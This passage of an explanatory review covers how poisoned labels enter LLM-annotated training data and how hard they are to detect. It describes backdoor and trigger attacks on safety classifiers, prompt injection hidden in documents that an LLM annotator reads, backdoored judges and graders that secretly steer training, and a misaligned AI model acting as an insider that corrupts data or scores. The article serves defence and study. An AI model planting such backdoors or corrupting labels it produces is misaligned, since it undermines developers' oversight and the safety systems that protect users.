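# Detecting a few poisoned labels in training data annotated by language models

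## What a poisoned label is and how language models label data

Many machine-learning systems learn from labelled examples. A spam filter, for instance, learns from emails marked "spam" or "not spam". People once wrote nearly all such labels. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now write many of them, because they can label hundreds of thousands of texts faster and more cheaply than a team of people. A model used this way is called an LLM annotator.

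A poisoned label is one that someone has made wrong on purpose, so that a model trained on it will behave as that person wants. The attacker usually wants the model to have a hidden behaviour. For example, a safety filter might work normally except when a message contains a phrase known to the attacker. A few dozen poisoned labels can be enough, even in a dataset of tens of thousands. They are hard to find because they are so few and are mixed in with many more labels that are wrong by accident.

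### From guidelines to a trained model

An annotation project begins with a codebook, a set of written guidelines that lists the possible labels and defines what belongs under each. The project team puts the codebook, or the relevant part of it, into a prompt, adds the item to label, and specifies the format of the answer. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), which presents a method for auditing codebooks, treats a label as the joint product of the codebook, the model with its prompt, and settings such as how much randomness the model uses. The audit holds the model, prompt and settings fixed, so any change in the labels must come from the codebook. A wrong label can result from a problem in any of these, and the label alone doesn't show which.

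Careful teams test the labelling setup before they use it at scale. For *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a study of how people learn from chatbots, two researchers independently labelled the same sample of conversations and settled their disagreements. The team calibrated its prompts and froze the workflow before running it over whole collections of chats. Software checked that each answer had the required format, but this check can't catch a wrong answer in the right format. The team also recorded which provider, software version and prompt version produced the labels, which an investigator would need if a batch later looked suspicious.

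*DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) describes a full pipeline from raw text to a trained safety classifier, a model that decides whether a message to or from a chatbot is dangerous. The team started with 1,918,565 samples from existing safety datasets, most of them already labelled. GLM-5.1, a Chinese LLM, relabelled every sample under one scheme. If the new safety label matched the old one, the team kept the sample. If the two differed, GLM-5.1 labelled the sample three more times. When all three runs agreed on the correction, human experts either confirmed the new label or discarded the sample. When the runs disagreed, the sample was labelled "borderline". This left 1,121,574 samples, which the team balanced across categories and cut to 811,897. They then trained a classifier with four billion parameters, small enough to screen messages as they arrive.

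The experts in this pipeline read only a selected part of the items whose old and new labels disagree. Samples whose labels agree go into training without anyone reading them, so the procedure does not detect an error that both labels share.

Other teams filter differently. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which describes a Chinese-language safety classifier, settled each label by a majority vote of four LLMs, with a fifth to break ties. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, built a safety dataset of more than 208,000 items, mostly by converting the labels of older datasets to a common scheme. One LLM wrote an explanation for each label, a second discarded items whose label and explanation were inconsistent, and people then spot-checked the data. Such human checking is now typical, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *DALL*, a paper on labelling tools, that people increasingly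 validate or correct LLM labels instead of writing labels from scratch.

### Class labels, preference labels and graders' scores

The labels in DT-Guard are class labels, which put an item into one of a fixed set of categories. Each message gets an intent (normal, risky or attack), a risk category, and a verdict (safe, unsafe or borderline). Poisoning a class label means writing the wrong category.

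A preference label records which of two answers to the same question is better. Developers use such labels to teach a chatbot what a good answer looks like. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred open models, describes more than 200,000 pairs of chosen and rejected answers, for which a leading LLM acted as judge. The developers trained on them with direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, DPO minimises

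−log σ(β(d⁺ − d⁻)),

where d⁺ is the logarithm of how much more probable the model makes the chosen answer than a frozen reference copy does, d⁻ is the same quantity for the rejected answer, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes d⁺ up relative to d⁻. If an attacker swaps the two answers, the sign inside the brackets flips and the same formula teaches the model to favour the worse one.

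Some developers use preference labels to train a reward model, which then scores answers during further training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes data for such models that LLMs labelled and people verified. The people were allowed to consult frontier LLMs, so a label checked by a human can also reflect a second model's output.

Graders' scores are numbers that an LLM gives to an answer, usually against a list of criteria. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for this kind of grading, includes an experiment with 402 prompts and about seven criteria for each. A Gemini model judged the answers, and its overall score was used directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and is adjusted toward those that score well. The mean score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third. The grader in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric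 Rewards* (2026) gives 0, 0.5 or 1 on most criteria and adds a sentence or two of reasons, while Huang and colleagues used a judge that returns only 0 or 1. The grader produces such scores during training, for answers that did not exist beforehand, so an auditor has no finished file of labels to inspect in advance.

### Deliberate errors, accidents and bias

An ordinary label error is a wrong label that nobody intended. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) rightly lists inaccurate LLM-written labels and data poisoning as separate pitfalls in security research, since their causes and remedies differ. LLM annotators make many ordinary errors. For example, an LLM judge's choice between two answers is known to depend sometimes on which one it reads first. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), the judge compared 382 pairs of answers in both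 orders and made the same choice in 307 of them, about 80%. The researchers trained only on pairs from this consistent group. Otherwise, many of the other 75 would have entered the training set with nearly random labels.

A single wrong label is not enough to tell an accidental error from a deliberate one. If a request for help with a weapon is labeled "safe", the label looks the same whether the annotator made a mistake or a saboteur edited the file. Comparing many labels may expose the difference, because poisoned examples share some feature that the attacker needs the model to associate with the wrong label.

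A shared pattern among errors doesn't prove poisoning either, because LLM annotators also have biases. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that some older models, such as Flan-T5, labelled too few messages as abusive, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat labelled too many. Each model's bias was consistent across several datasets and prompts. A vague codebook entry can also produce the same mistake repeatedly. These errors are systematic, like poisoned labels, but they are unintentional and usually affect a broad class of inputs.

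In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the text and leaves the label correct, which is nearly the reverse of poisoning a label. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses malware classification as an example in its official catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Anyone can submit a file to a threat-sharing platform, but antivirus software assigns the label. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as clean-label if a person would agree with the label on every altered item. A reviewer who checks only whether labels are right will therefore miss the attack, however many items they read.

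At the other end, some attacks change only the labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies one such attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Flipping 3% of the training labels produced a model that misclassified 99.7% of the images the attacker later tampered with. Many attacks on text both add a phrase to an item and give it a false label. Those labels are poisoned too, and the defender can look for the added phrase as well as the false label.

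### Backdoors, triggers and targets

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word or phrase, but Fendley and colleagues also count properties that a search for a fixed string would miss, such as the grammatical form of a sentence. An attacker can also poison every text on some topic without changing the wording of the texts.

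NIST sorts poisoning attacks by what they damage. An availability attack makes a model worse at everything. A targeted attack changes its answers on a few chosen inputs, and a backdoor attack changes its answers on any input that contains a trigger. Some writers use "targeted" to mean attacks that push the model toward one specific wrong answer instead of any wrong answer. NIST's sense is more useful for detection because it specifies which inputs are affected.

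The standard measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the trained model does what the attacker wanted. This rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for a clean model, which also makes mistakes. In Dey and Islam's experiments, a model trained on correct labels misclassified 6.1% of triggered dog images as cats, but only 0.1% of triggered truck images as deer. A 6% success rate would therefore show a real effect for the trucks but not for the dogs.

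Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, give an example of targeted poisoning. They imagine a security team that guards critical infrastructure and receives far too many alerts, about 90% of which need no action. The team uses a fine-tuned LLM (one trained further for a particular job) to filter out the harmless ones. To poison such a model, they added 100 malicious alerts about a single user, all labelled benign, to 1,000 correctly labelled synthetic alerts. They trained two small models on the mixture and tested them on 100 more malicious alerts about the same user.

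| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: overall accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: user's malicious alerts dismissed | Qwen3 4B: overall accuracy | Qwen3 4B: user's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Clean data | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

Both poisoned models scored far better overall than they had before fine-tuning, but they dismissed every real alert about the chosen user. A team that compared only the overall scores would have thought the poisoned model was an improvement.

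The experiment is weak evidence about small numbers of poisoned labels, though. The poisoned alerts made up about 9% of the data and 40% of all the malicious alerts in it. The clean Qwen3 model already missed 71% of the user's alerts, so poisoning raised its miss rate by only 29 points, compared with 80 for Llama. The identical scores of 82.7% are also suspicious. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 scored 17.3% and dismissed none of the user's alerts, as it would if it called every alert malicious and 17.3% of the test set were malicious. A model that called every alert benign would score 82.7% on the same set, so the poisoned models may have learned to do that rather than to treat one user differently. Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report separate results for other users' malicious alerts, which would settle the question.

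### Thirty-two labels in 33,000

The poison count, b, is the number of poisoned examples in a dataset. The poison fraction, f = b/n, is that count divided by the total number of examples, n.

For example, a safety classifier might be trained on 33,000 queries that an LLM pipeline has labelled harmful or harmless, including 32 harmful queries that contain a trigger and are labelled "harmless". Here b = 32 and f = 32/33,000, or 0.097%. These sizes are realistic, since *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports installing a backdoor with roughly these numbers. If we assume that 5% of the other labels are wrong by accident, the dataset also contains about 1,650 ordinary errors, or about fifty for every poisoned label. Real error rates vary a good deal with the task and the annotator.

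A training set of 33,000 examples is fairly small by current standards. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, lists training sets ranging from 10,500 examples for Google's ShieldGemma to 1.19 million for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. In a set the size of Qwen3Guard's, 32 poisoned labels would be about one in 37,000.

Measuring overall accuracy can reveal some attacks, but it won't reveal 32 poisoned labels. NIST notes that availability attacks usually show up in standard performance measures because they cause a large drop. If someone could check all 33,000 labels against the truth, they would find that the 32 poisoned ones had lowered the share of correct labels only from 95.0% to 94.9%.

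The trained model's accuracy is no more revealing. Let q be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on ordinary inputs + q × accuracy on triggered inputs.

When the trigger is a phrase that only the attacker knows, an independently collected test set almost certainly has q = 0. The second term is then zero, so the model can fail on every triggered input without lowering its test accuracy. Even if one test input in a thousand contained the trigger and the model got all of them wrong, accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. That is less than the standard error from sampling the test items, which is about 0.3 points for a model with 95% accuracy on 5,000 items.

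The remaining term is the first, the harm that poison does to ordinary performance as a side effect. This harm can be visible when the poison fraction is high. The label-flipping attack that Dey and Islam study lowered accuracy by about three points, but it changed 3% of the labels, about thirty times the fraction poisoned in the safety classifier's data.

Testing on held-out data from the same pipeline can give a backdoored model a slightly higher score than a clean one. If the developers set aside a random tenth of the 33,000 queries as a test set, it will contain about three of the poisoned examples, with their false labels. A backdoored model gives those same false answers, which count as correct.

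## How wrong labels get into machine-labelled data

Accuracy tests won't reveal a few dozen poisoned labels, so an investigator needs other evidence. The available evidence depends on how the labels got in. An attacker can edit the finished labels, plant text that misleads the annotator, supply an annotator that already has a backdoor, or control the grader that scores a model during training.

### Editing the finished labels

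The most direct method is to edit the dataset. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that flipping labels requires direct control over them, and gives the example of a malicious annotator who marks the worse of two answers as the better one. *Insider Training*, by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, considers who might have that control inside an AI company, such as an employee who can edit training datasets or a misaligned AI model that the company uses to generate training data or score answers. An AI agent that only merges or cleans data files could do the same damage if it can write to them.

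Labels edited after annotation no longer match the annotator's original answers. If the team kept those answers, comparing them with the dataset would reveal the 32 poisoned labels in the running example. Without the original answers, the team can run the annotator again, but this test is less precise because an LLM's answers can vary between runs. If 1% of labels changed between two untampered runs, the 32 would be mixed in with about 330 harmless differences.

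### Text that instructs the annotator

An LLM annotator receives its instructions and the item to label together, as text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) distinguishes the trusted prompt, which the system's designers write, from the untrusted data, which comes from outside. In a prompt injection attack, the data contains an instruction that the model may follow instead of the prompt. The attacker therefore doesn't need access to the dataset and can simply post text where the team will collect it, or send messages to a chatbot whose logs the team will label.

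Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, tested this by putting sums such as 1 + 2 in PDF files, along with a line telling the model to give a particular answer. On a single multiple-choice question, GPT-4o gave whatever answer the line specified, even when the line was in white text invisible to a human reader. DeepSeek-V3 ignored the white text but followed the same line in black. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered nearly everything correctly. When the researchers added a warning to the prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 recovered, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. Because the experiment used so few questions, and models from 2024 and 2025, it shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is now.

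Later results suggest that the problem persists, at least for small models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that injected text succeeded in 73.8% of cases when the LLM judge was a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, and in 72.3% when it was a Gemma model with 27 billion. The larger model was almost as vulnerable as the smaller one, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model resisted several of the attacks better than either Gemma model.

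The form of the instruction also matters. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 conference papers with instructions hidden in them. General demands for a positive review had only minor effects, but instructions aimed at one field of the review, such as the rating, changed the result. This is a concern for labelling, where the whole output is often a single field.

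Injected text usually leaves a good trace because it stays in the item. An auditor can search for sentences that address a language model, or remove a suspicious sentence and label the item again. To check for hidden text, an auditor can also give the annotator a picture of the page instead of the file, and inspect the item if the label changes. When Guo and colleagues gave their models screenshots of two of the files, none of the models detected the white text, though two files are a very small test.

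### An annotator that already has a backdoor

An attacker can also compromise the annotator before it labels anything. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies and separates attacks on LLM judges from attacks carried out through them. Backdooring an annotator combines the two, since the attacker corrupts the judge to corrupt the models trained on its labels.

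In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as a judge that scores answers from 1 to 5, using training data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. They had it score 80 answers that contained the trigger. The experiment compared attackers with three levels of access to the judge's training data. An attacker who posts text on the web controls the text but not its score. A malicious annotator also controls the scores, but not which examples end up in training. Someone who supplies the finished model, for instance through a public download site, controls everything.

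| What the attacker controls | Mean score, clean judge | Mean score, poisoned judge | Answers given 5 out of 5 by the poisoned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Text and scores | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25% |
| Text, scores and choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

These results are for a rare-word trigger. With full control, poisoning only 1% of the data still produced the top score 81.2% of the time. Ordinary quality, measured by the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers, did not fall in any of the three cases in the table, but some triggers based on writing style or grammar lowered it noticeably.

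The team also poisoned a guard model, a classifier much like the one in the running example. The share of unsafe prompts containing the trigger that it classified as safe rose from 45.0% to 82.9%, while its accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 92.7%. The backdoor accounts for less than half of the 82.9%, because the starting rate was already high.

This route leaves little evidence in the labels. Nobody has edited them, and running the annotator again produces the same false answers. A person or a different model might disagree with the labels, but only on items that contain the trigger. Tong and colleagues examined only the judge's own scores and did not train another model on them, so they did not test whether the backdoor would carry over into such a model.

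### One model in place of many people

When a crowd of people writes the labels, an attacker who controls one worker usually controls very little. Suppose that each item goes to three workers drawn at random and the majority decides. If a fraction a of the workers collude and the honest ones make no mistakes, the colluders decide an item with probability

3a²(1 − a) + a³ = 3a² − 2a³.

For a = 1%, this is 0.03%, or about ten of the 33,000 items, and the colluders can't choose which ten. For a = 5%, it is about 240 items. The protection therefore weakens quickly as the group grows, and it disappears if the project collects only one label per item. By contrast, an attacker who controls a single LLM annotator can choose the label of every item that contains the trigger, in every dataset the model labels. The DT-Guard team passed 1.9 million samples through one model.

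*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that LLMs agreed with the study's human coders more often than crowd workers did. A team that switches from crowd workers to an LLM may well get fewer ordinary errors but lose the protection of having many separate annotators. A team that keeps its crowd workers also loses that protection if they paste their tasks into the same chatbot.

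LLM errors also tend to be systematic. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) notes that an LLM judge may favour the answer it reads first, or the longer one. Asking the same model several times averages out random errors but repeats systematic ones. Raising the randomness of its answers may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which changing the sampling settings and the prompt did not make one model's outputs more varied.

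DT-Guard's three extra runs of the same annotator would not expose a backdoor in the annotator, because all three would agree on the false label. The comparison with the older labels could expose it. If the old label was correct, the disagreement would send the item to a human expert.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and measured how strongly their errors went together. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

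k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the nine judges are worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same φ would not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. If one model is run nine times and makes the same mistakes each time, φ is 1 and the nine runs are worth a single vote. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators on the three datasets is 4.0 to 5.8. That comparison probably makes the humans look more accurate than they were, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake most people share would not count.

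Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so using better models may not prevent shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that methods for estimating error rates from disagreements between annotators usually assume independent errors and fail when models share them.

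These figures all describe ordinary errors. A backdoor planted in one company's model might not exist in another's, unless both models learned from the same poisoned source. A second model could therefore be more useful against poisoning than these correlations suggest.

### Whether false labels alone are enough

A backdoored annotator changes only labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) showed that this can be enough to plant a backdoor, at least for images. Researchers had long believed that the trigger also had to be added to the training inputs. Jha, Hayase and Oh, who wrote the paper, changed 1,000 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10, left the images unchanged, and trained a standard image classifier on the result. When they added a faint wave pattern to test images of trucks, the model gave the attacker's chosen label 99.4% of the time. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less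 than two percentage points.

To choose the 1,000 labels, the researchers first trained a model with an ordinary backdoor, then searched by computer for false labels that would push a new model's training in the same direction. Simpler methods needed about ten times as many labels. The search works less well when the attacker knows only part of the training data. The result also depends on the trigger. A pattern of patches in the corners reached 95.3% with 300 false labels, while a trigger that altered three pixels reached 29.9% with 1,500.

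The attack depended less on the type of model, since labels designed for one network still worked 98% of the time on a somewhat different one. The success rate fell to 40%, with 1,500 false labels, when the victim retrained only the last layer of a large pretrained model. This last case is closest to current practice with text, where teams usually fine-tune a large pretrained model.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to text. A faint pattern may resemble variation that ordinary images already contain, so false labels could teach a model to react to it. But if a rare phrase appears nowhere in the training texts, it is hard to see how labels alone could do the same. An attacker with access only to labels could instead use topics, styles or lengths that occur in ordinary text. Draganov and colleagues cite one example, in which Wang and others made a language model write longer answers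 by changing a small percentage of preference scores. However, this was a general change in behaviour rather than a backdoor with a trigger.

### Whether a backdoor passes from one model to the next

Jha and colleagues also trained a student model on labels from a backdoored teacher. The teacher gave the attacker's answer on 99.9% of triggered images, but the student did so on only 0.2%. The teacher had labelled only images without the trigger, so its labels were ordinary. The backdoor did pass to the student when the researchers designed the teacher's labels to transfer it, using probabilities for each class instead of a single answer.

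Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, found much the same with text. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on data that was 2% poisoned, had it answer new, ordinary questions, and counted the answers with poisoned content. They report a share below 0.1%, but their detailed results show up to 0.45% for ordinary backdoors and 1.10% for one method of inserting false facts. All of these shares are lower than the 2% in the original data.

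The reason is again that the trigger rarely appears in the questions the model is given. Liang and colleagues found that between 0.00% and 0.24% of the questions in large public datasets related to the poisoned topics. Poisoning the first model more heavily would not help the attacker, since it does not change which questions people ask.

This is evidence against the idea that poison spreads easily from model to model. But even a small share can be enough for an attack. In the running example, 0.1% of 33,000 items is 33, about as many as the attacker needs. Those items would have to include the trigger as well as the false answer. That is plausible when the trigger is a topic people ask about anyway, but unlikely when it is a secret phrase.

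The poison did spread when the attacker embedded it inside ordinary training answers, so that the first model repeated it in reply to unrelated questions. For the backdoor attacks, the share of poisoned answers then rose to between 22% and 67%, which should be much easier to notice than 32 labels. In most of the tests, this method also made the original backdoor less reliable.

This study assumes that the attacker has no influence over the questions. That assumption is crucial for labelling, and a team that labels public posts or user messages can't make it. Someone who has planted a backdoor in the annotator can also submit texts that contain the trigger, and the annotator will mislabel exactly those texts. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Tong and colleagues tested this combination, but it avoids the obstacle that stopped the poison in both transfer experiments.

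### A grader that steers the model it scores

In reinforcement learning, the grader's scores take the place of labels. Draganov and colleagues tested whether a grader that was openly training Google's Gemma 3 12B to give shorter answers could also secretly train it to favour either turkeys or the United Kingdom.

The team took 500 prompts from a public dataset and replaced some of them with prompts that encouraged the model to talk about the chosen subject. Each answer received scores for brevity and coherence, and a hidden score of +1 for praising the subject, −1 for criticising it or 0 for not mentioning it. Before training, the model preferred the subject to an alternative in about 20% of comparisons. With a quarter of the prompts replaced, it did so in more than 40% by the 120th training step, which the team counted as success. Its answers also became shorter, which was the open purpose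 of the training. Only the model trained to like turkeys also began to name its subject as its favourite.

The experiment shows that one set of scores can serve both purposes. However, the attacker replaced 125 of 500 prompts and controlled the scoring throughout, so this is not a case of a few poisoned labels. The model's results on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, also fell by roughly 10 to 15 points, which a developer would probably notice.

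Filters could also look for the replaced prompts, with mixed success. A filter that compared the prompts' meaning with clean data caught 68% of the turkey prompts but only 6% of the specially written UK ones, and wrongly flagged at most 1% of clean prompts. Removing a random tenth of the data should have made no difference, but it weakened the UK attack about as much as the filters did, so the UK results are too noisy to show that any filter worked.

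### What records and access limits can stop

A provenance record is a log of where each label came from. It should include the item's source, the annotator's version, the prompt, the settings, the raw answer, and every later change with the name of whoever made it.

Such a log works well against someone who edits finished labels. A program can compare 33,000 labels with 33,000 logged answers in seconds, and any difference is suspect unless the log records who corrected the label. This only works if the people and AI agents who can change the labels can't also change the log. Restricting write access to the labels reduces the number of possible culprits, but it does not stop a reviewer whose job is to correct them. Thirty-two false corrections from that reviewer would look like any others, although the log would at least show who made them. If a second person had to approve each correction,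 the false ones would get through only if that person colluded with the reviewer or checked carelessly.

Neither measure stops injected text, because the attacker never writes to the dataset and the log correctly shows that the annotator gave the recorded answer. Once someone has found one item with injected text, the log can help them find others from the same account or website.

Records also do little to reveal a backdoored annotator. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, can confirm that a downloaded model is identical to the one its developer published, but not that the published model is free of backdoors. A team that uses a model over the internet usually can't make even this check. Here the log is mainly useful for limiting the damage, because it lists every dataset the annotator has labelled.

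The team can restrict who edits a grader's scoring instructions and store each score with the answer it was given for. These measures would catch an employee who quietly changes the instructions, but they would not stop a misaligned grader model, because it needs no access beyond scoring answers.

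## How many poisoned labels an attack needs

The success of an attack could depend on the poison count or on the poison fraction, and the difference matters more as datasets grow. In a dataset the size of Qwen3Guard's, the attack in the running example would need about 1,150 poisoned labels if success depends on the fraction, but still only 32 if it depends on the count. Most experiments with a rare trigger suggest that success depends on the count, though the count needed ranges from a few dozen to about a thousand. Attacks without a trigger can depend on the fraction.

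### More clean data, same number of poisons

In pretraining, a language model first learns from an enormous collection of text. Earlier studies of poisoning at this stage assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, as is usual, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The team added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger, and ran each configuration three times.

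The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and pretraining text has no labels. The team's fine-tuning experiments are closer to labelling. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German when a trigger was present. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

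For the Llama experiments, a computer search for a simple formula gave

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b).

As b rises, 0.86^b shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches its ceiling of 86%. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. These exact figures are not very reliable, because the corresponding formula for GPT-3.5 gives 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the experiments needed 50 to 90. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas could fit equally well. The very slow growth with n is better supported, because it is visible in the raw results.

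The count also depends on how the developer trains the model. The learning rate sets how far each example moves the model. With GPT-3.5 and 1,000 examples, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Poisoned examples worked best when they were mixed evenly through the data. When they were placed at the start, their effect mostly wore off during the clean training that followed.

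In the Llama experiments, the team included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, for every poisoned example. The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions, with no examples of how to treat harmful requests. The experiments therefore show that unrelated clean data does not weaken the attack, but not what happens when the clean data contradicts the poisoned examples.

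### The safety classifier experiments

The experiment closest to the running example is by Bowers and colleagues, from Anthropic's programme for outside research fellows. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, to recognise questions that could help someone cause biological harm. The training sets had about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 queries. The researchers added 0, 8, 16 or 32 poisoned examples to each set. Each poisoned example was a harmful query that began with a trigger phrase and was labelled "harmless". They trained three classifiers for each combination, choosing the poisoned examples afresh each time.

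With 32 poisoned examples, the classifiers passed nearly 100% of harmful queries that contained the trigger, at all three training set sizes. The backdoor did not weaken as the poisoned fraction of the training set fell from about 0.4% to 0.1%. Thirty-two was the highest count in these runs and the only one that the researchers describe as reliable.

This is good evidence that the fraction was not decisive, but it covers only a fourfold range of dataset sizes and a single trigger. The trigger phrase was also worded as a reason to let the message through, so the classifier may have learned it more easily than a string of nonsense. Bowers and colleagues did not test that possibility, but they did test whether adding prompt injections, which resemble the trigger, to the training data would make the classifier harder to poison. When they added injections to 1% of the harmful queries and 1% of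 the harmless ones, about 32 poisoned examples were still enough.

Direct counterexamples had a much larger effect. For each poisoned query, the researchers added a correctly labeled harmful query containing an altered version of the trigger, mainly to see whether this would preserve the classifier's resistance to other attacks. The classifier then needed 256 poisoned examples instead of 32 to learn that the exact trigger phrase meant "harmless" but close variants did not.

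The team repeated the attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, with data from one of Anthropic's internal classifiers. With 32 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on 67 of 100 test queries, and with 128 it worked on all 100. These runs included counterexamples, so they compare more closely with the earlier runs that needed 256 poisoned examples than with those that needed 32. The counterexamples were probably easier to tell apart from the trigger this time, since most used a shortened version of it.

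Each setting had only one training run, so the 67 is hard to interpret. Testing 100 queries measures how well that one classifier's backdoor works, but doesn't measure how much another run would differ. In one setting in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested a more complicated backdoor. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands, learned to send away the user's credentials once the date reached a certain year. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. Success again followed the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the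 data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

No single number of poisoned labels applies to every attack. An agent that must do its ordinary work, add a forbidden command and not mention it has more to learn than a classifier that must change one answer. This plausibly explains the gap between 32 and 750, though the experiments also differ in their models, data and triggers.

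### Why clean data may not dilute a trigger

A simple calculation explains much of this. Suppose that b poisoned examples share some feature and carry the attacker's label, while m clean examples have the same feature and carry the correct label. A model that relies on this feature alone, and fits the data as well as possible, will give the attacker's label with probability

b / (b + m).

If the feature is a secret phrase, m is zero and the probability is 1, however large the rest of the dataset is. If the feature is a topic that appears in 1% of the clean data, m is about 330 in the running example, and 32 poisoned labels give a probability of 9%. In a dataset ten times as large, the same 32 labels give a probability of 1%. The attack on the topic therefore depends on the fraction of labels that are poisoned.

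An attacker who can change existing labels can get around this, because each clean example turned into a poisoned one raises b and lowers m. A backdoored annotator could mislabel every harmful message on the topic, leaving no clean examples to contradict the false labels. The poison count would then equal the number of such messages.

The calculation leaves out how a model learns, and a real model needs more than one or two examples even when m is zero. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, give a fuller account. They represent each input as a list of numbers, and the trigger as a fixed shift added to that list. Under some conditions on the data and the measure of error, they prove that

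error on triggered inputs ≤ E/f + K(h/f)^α.

Here E is the model's average error on data like the poisoned training set, and K and α are constants that depend on how one measures error. The overlap, h, is the chance that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average in the direction of the trigger.

The first term follows from averaging. Triggered inputs are a fraction f of the data, so the model's error on them adds f times that error to E. The second term covers confusion between triggered and clean inputs. If clean inputs do not vary in the trigger's direction, h is zero and even a tiny shift can serve as a trigger. If they follow a bell curve in every direction, the trigger must be longer to stand out, and the length it needs grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of n.

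This supports the idea that a trigger works best where there is little clean data, but it does not prove that 32 examples in 33,000 are enough. At that fraction, 1/f is about 1,030, so the bound is uninformative unless E is far below 0.1%. Wang and colleagues left open the question of when an attack can succeed as the poisoned fraction approaches zero.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough for a backdoor attack on some simple models. One is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of the input and classifies it by whether the total is positive. Training penalises both large weights and errors, and a constant C sets how much errors count.

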